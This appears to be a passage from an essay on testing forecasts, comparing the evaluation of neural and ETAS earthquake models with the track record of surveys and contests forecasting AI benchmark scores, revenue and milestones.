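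Comparisons with a baseline seem to have become more common. An earlier review found that 47% of 77 papers published up to 2019 included one, compared with about two-thirds of the larger set that Zhang and colleagues surveyed.

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) describes an influential but flawed test. AI researchers had been testing their models on a set of Japanese earthquakes that left out November 2010 to December 2011 because the sequences were "too long" and "outliers". Those months include the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The set also alternated between training and testing periods, so a model could train on the aftershocks of an earthquake and then be tested on the weeks just before them.

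Stockman and colleagues built a fairer set from Californian data, with the test period always after the training period. They ran five neural models on it, all of which other researchers had said were good at forecasting earthquakes, and none outperformed ETAS overall. Two of the five could generate daily forecasts for the kind of number test that CSEP uses. A perfectly calibrated model should pass it on about 95% of days:

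| Earthquake catalogue | ETAS | SMASH (neural) | DSTPP (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| San Jacinto fault zone | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |

The neural models did best in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate that isn't quite realistic. They did worst after large earthquakes, when people most need a forecast. One reason is that the neural models received the times and places of earlier earthquakes but not their magnitudes, and some could use only the last 20 earthquakes. ETAS uses all earlier earthquakes and forecasts far more aftershocks after a large one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these five designs than against neural networks in general.

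A more recent design supports that reading. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a neural network the output of ETAS as well as the recent earthquakes and their magnitudes. When the network could also learn from small earthquakes, it forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more better than ETAS alone in an Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017. It also had the best scores for timing on five Californian catalogues. But it doesn't forecast where earthquakes will happen, and it was tested on past data, as the HKJ hybrids were in their successful tests.

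Xiong and colleagues found that the network did not consistently forecast the magnitude of the next earthquake better than the Gutenberg-Richter law. People who want to know whether a swarm will end in disaster, as they did in L'Aquila, are asking mainly about magnitude.

### Waiting for the large ones

Forecasts of large earthquakes also take the longest to test. Italy had 14 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in five years, barely enough to identify one good model. If b is 1, earthquakes two magnitudes larger are 100 times rarer, so Italy would need about 500 years to record 14 of magnitude 6.95 or more. Testing on moderate earthquakes is no faster in California. Bayona and colleagues scored the next-day models on earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, but two of their test periods, which together lasted more than five years, had only seven and six such earthquakes. The models' gains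 over HKJ fluctuated greatly at the start of each period.

Testing the whole world is much faster, since about 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen every year. But a global test measures only a model's average performance, and a model that works well around the Pacific may work poorly in Italy.

The other solution is to test models on small earthquakes and assume that the results hold for large ones. This is reasonable to the extent that large earthquakes are small ones that kept going, but a good score on small ones cannot confirm it. Of the 97 earthquakes in the Italian daily test, 83 were below magnitude 4.95. A model could give 96 small earthquakes twice as much probability as the reference does, and the one destructive earthquake a twentieth as much. If both models expect the same total number of earthquakes, this one gains 96 × ln 2, or 66.5 points, on the small ones and loses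 ln 20, or 3 points, on the destructive one. Its final score of 63.5 would look excellent, but anyone who relied on it for the destructive earthquake would have been better off with the long-run average.

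## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

AI forecasters can practise on small events too. AI companies regularly report their revenue and their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, and several groups have collected forecasts of these figures since 2021. Most of the figures grew faster than forecasters expected. But many of them rise together, so they provide fewer independent tests of forecasters than there are figures.

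### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. They had to forecast the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30, 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, gave the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (maths contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
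| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (understanding videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool an AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. The highest score before that was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the timing cannot explain another miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50%, even with four more years.

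Some forecasters learned from earlier errors. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of the range he expected. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus had done about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters had badly underestimated MMLU again.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which produced the extinction estimates from AI experts and superforecasters, also asked about nearer events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that occurred:

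| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (another benchmark) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

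### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, asking 352 of them in two ways when machines would be able to do everything people can. Alexander compares the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median answer was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace considered the two questions equivalent, but the median answers were 77 years apart.

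The difference persisted in the 2023 survey, where the median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for full automation, as Sarma and colleagues report. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Surveying more researchers does not remove a wording effect that influences all of them, even though a large sample makes the median look precise.

The 2016 answers were also inconsistent about near-term events. Researchers gave 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of mastering one image-recognition task. Asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026, they again said 50%, even though that allowed six more years. When a researcher says "50% by 2040", the number may therefore be made up on the spot, and listeners should not treat it like a probability from a forecaster whose calibration has been measured.

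Alexander also scored the researchers on 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a school history essay. By 2023, the 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, which is a good record. When Grace repeated the questions in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. That score looks worse than it is because the earliest of those dates was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

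A better test is how unlikely the researchers had thought it was that the nine early milestones would come so soon. For eight of them, they had given it less than a 10% chance. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would have come that early. AI had already reached at least three of the nine before the survey, so the researchers were wrong about what it could already do. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey, although the median forecasts for those were four to ten years.

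The forecast that missed by the most years was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

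LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about the same problems. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would at least substantially help to solve one by 2040. The OpenAI solution came about a year after the survey, but one early success does not show that 60% was too low.

### The AI 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast the following year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

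| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, with human experts at 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
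| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group forecast benchmark scores well, but it predicted only about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. It overestimated scores on SWE-bench, partly because scores on earlier benchmarks had usually risen quickly to near the maximum once they passed the halfway mark. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

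The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers would go from medium to high, and it did. A question about AI's ability to persuade could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a survey called LEAP, in which 339 experts make precise forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

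One question asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the experts expected an AI to solve about two in 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems. On either figure the experts' 2026 forecast was too low, but only by about three or six problems.

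In spring 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% task horizon, which was then an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, before the survey closed.

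Surveys of good panels can still include confusing questions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. A person's forecast of what other experts will conclude in 2030 can differ from that person's forecast of what will happen.

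### Checking Todd's comparison

Todd's October 2026 ranking used several of these LEAP questions. In it, superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, AI experts predicted faster progress, and company leaders predicted slightly too much. Todd's own forecasts also missed. They had AI scoring 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI passed that score a year early and reached 94% by September.

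The timing of the comparison favours the conclusion that people forecast too little progress. Many of the questions ran to the end of 2026. A forecast for December can be shown to be too low as soon as the score or revenue passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. In October, Todd could therefore count the low forecasts that had already failed, while the high ones were still open, including Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which might prove too high.

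This cannot explain the whole result. AI had beaten the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, a year early. Forecasts in the AI 2025 survey, whose deadline had passed for every question, also tended to be too low. Of the seven forecasts in the table above, three were clearly too low, two were very slightly low and two were too high.

How well forecasts score also depends on their subjects. Todd relied heavily on benchmarks and revenue, which AI companies work hard to raise. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment in the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. An AI might have lost marks for correct answers before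 then, so part of the later rise could come from the corrections.

The order of the groups is less certain than the overall finding. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but by spring 2026 this had reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. A company that decided in 2025 to trust experts over superforecasters would have had to reconsider within a year.

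AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd on company leaders, but it deliberately collects the most prominent predictions and counts a late success as a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known forecasts and found only one correct, the Olympiad gold. The four misses included Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Amodei's claim took Anthropic 14 to 18 months to meet, which fits Todd's rule that events leaders expect in six months take six to 18. Musk's claim was much further off.

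### How many tests are there?

A forecaster who gets 20 questions about AI right could have got most of them right just by guessing correctly that progress would be fast. An AI that improves at programming usually improves at mathematics and computer use as well, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey are closely correlated. Getting 20 unrelated questions right would be more impressive.

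Statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors on n questions all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 questions, that gives:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Independent questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor somewhere between about 4 and 65, depending on how closely the results are linked. Both figures treat each forecast probability as the chance of progress at least that fast. If the four results were independent, the experts gave all of them together a chance of 1 in 500 (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) and the superforecasters gave about 1 in 32,000, which favours the experts by a factor of 65. If any world in which AI wins Olympiad gold also brings the other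 three results, the chance of all four is just the chance of the gold. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, which favours the experts by a factor of less than four.

One product can also account for several surprises, as OpenAI's ChatGPT did when it reached five milestones from Grace's survey. Seismologists have the same problem with aftershocks. Ten of the 14 earthquakes in the five-year Italian test belonged to one sequence, so a model that did well there had passed closer to five independent tests than 14.

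Accuracy on these questions is also weak evidence of good judgment on larger ones. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the 38 short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

### "No change" or a continued trend

None of these comparisons shows how well a simple rule would have done. The 2022 tournament is one of the few that included such a test. Individual forecasters failed to beat two rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did better than most individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

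"No change" did well there because many of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. For AI it is a very easy forecast to beat. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $6.4 billion a year. Here are some forecasts for a year later, when the figure (now including xAI) was $30.4 billion:

| Forecast | Amount | Result ÷ forecast |
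|---|---|---|
| No change | $6.4 billion | 4.8 |
| Revenue doubles | $12.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Median in the AI 2025 survey | $16 billion | 1.9 |
| Revenue triples | $19.2 billion | 1.6 |

The survey respondents predicted AI revenue much better than a baseline of "no change", but showed no skill against a baseline of tripling. Many of them had reasoned that revenue was doubling or tripling each year, so either rate would have been a fair baseline to choose beforehand. They beat doubling but lost to tripling. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach more than triple that figure, which was still less than triple the correct one.

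Long-term earthquake forecasts avoid some of this difficulty because seismologists assume that a region's average rate of earthquakes stays about the same for centuries. They may estimate that rate badly from a short record, but a longer record should improve the estimate. With AI, older data can make the estimate worse. METR's task horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from an hour and a half in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the median expert's forecast. At METR's newer rate, a doubling every 131 days, it would reach 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six hours, which looked on track in October.

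In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster growth that began in 2024 would last. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one, which was sensible given the doubt, but they were too low because the faster rate continued. Todd also blames a mistake in extrapolating from low scores. A score that doubles every year goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, but a forecaster who sees the first step and adds two points a year expects only 10% at the end.

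The rate could change again, especially if AI speeds up its own development. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding and, seven months later, four times as fast. People tend to overestimate such gains, but that bias would have had to grow quickly to explain the whole rise. Progress could also slow, and forecasters who extend the recent trend would then be wrong on many questions at once.

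A reference can also become outdated when the forecaster is an AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the reputation of superforecasters, but a fair comparison does require people and AI systems to answer the same new questions.

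### The cost of doubting everything

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Rejecting a claim like that counts as a forecast under a scoring rule, and scores badly if the claim comes true, even though it feels cautious.

Suppose a sceptic gives every bold claim about AI a 1% chance, and a more open-minded forecaster gives each one 25%, about the average that experts in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results. Each time a claim fails, the sceptic scores better by log₂(0.99/0.75), or 0.4 bits. Each time one comes true, the sceptic scores worse by log₂(0.25/0.01), or 4.6 bits. The sceptic therefore gets the better total score only if fewer than about 8% of the claims come true. In AI Forecast Ledger's small collection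 of loud predictions, one in five came true.

A sceptic who gave every AI forecast a 1% chance would have done well on some claims, including Musk's and any that promised large effects on employment by 2026. This approach fails because it gives the same 1% to forecasts that only needed a visible trend to continue. Earthquake predictions rarely have such a trend behind them. The ordinary chance of the earthquake that Browning predicted at New Madrid was about 1 in 8,000, so even 1% would have been far too high.
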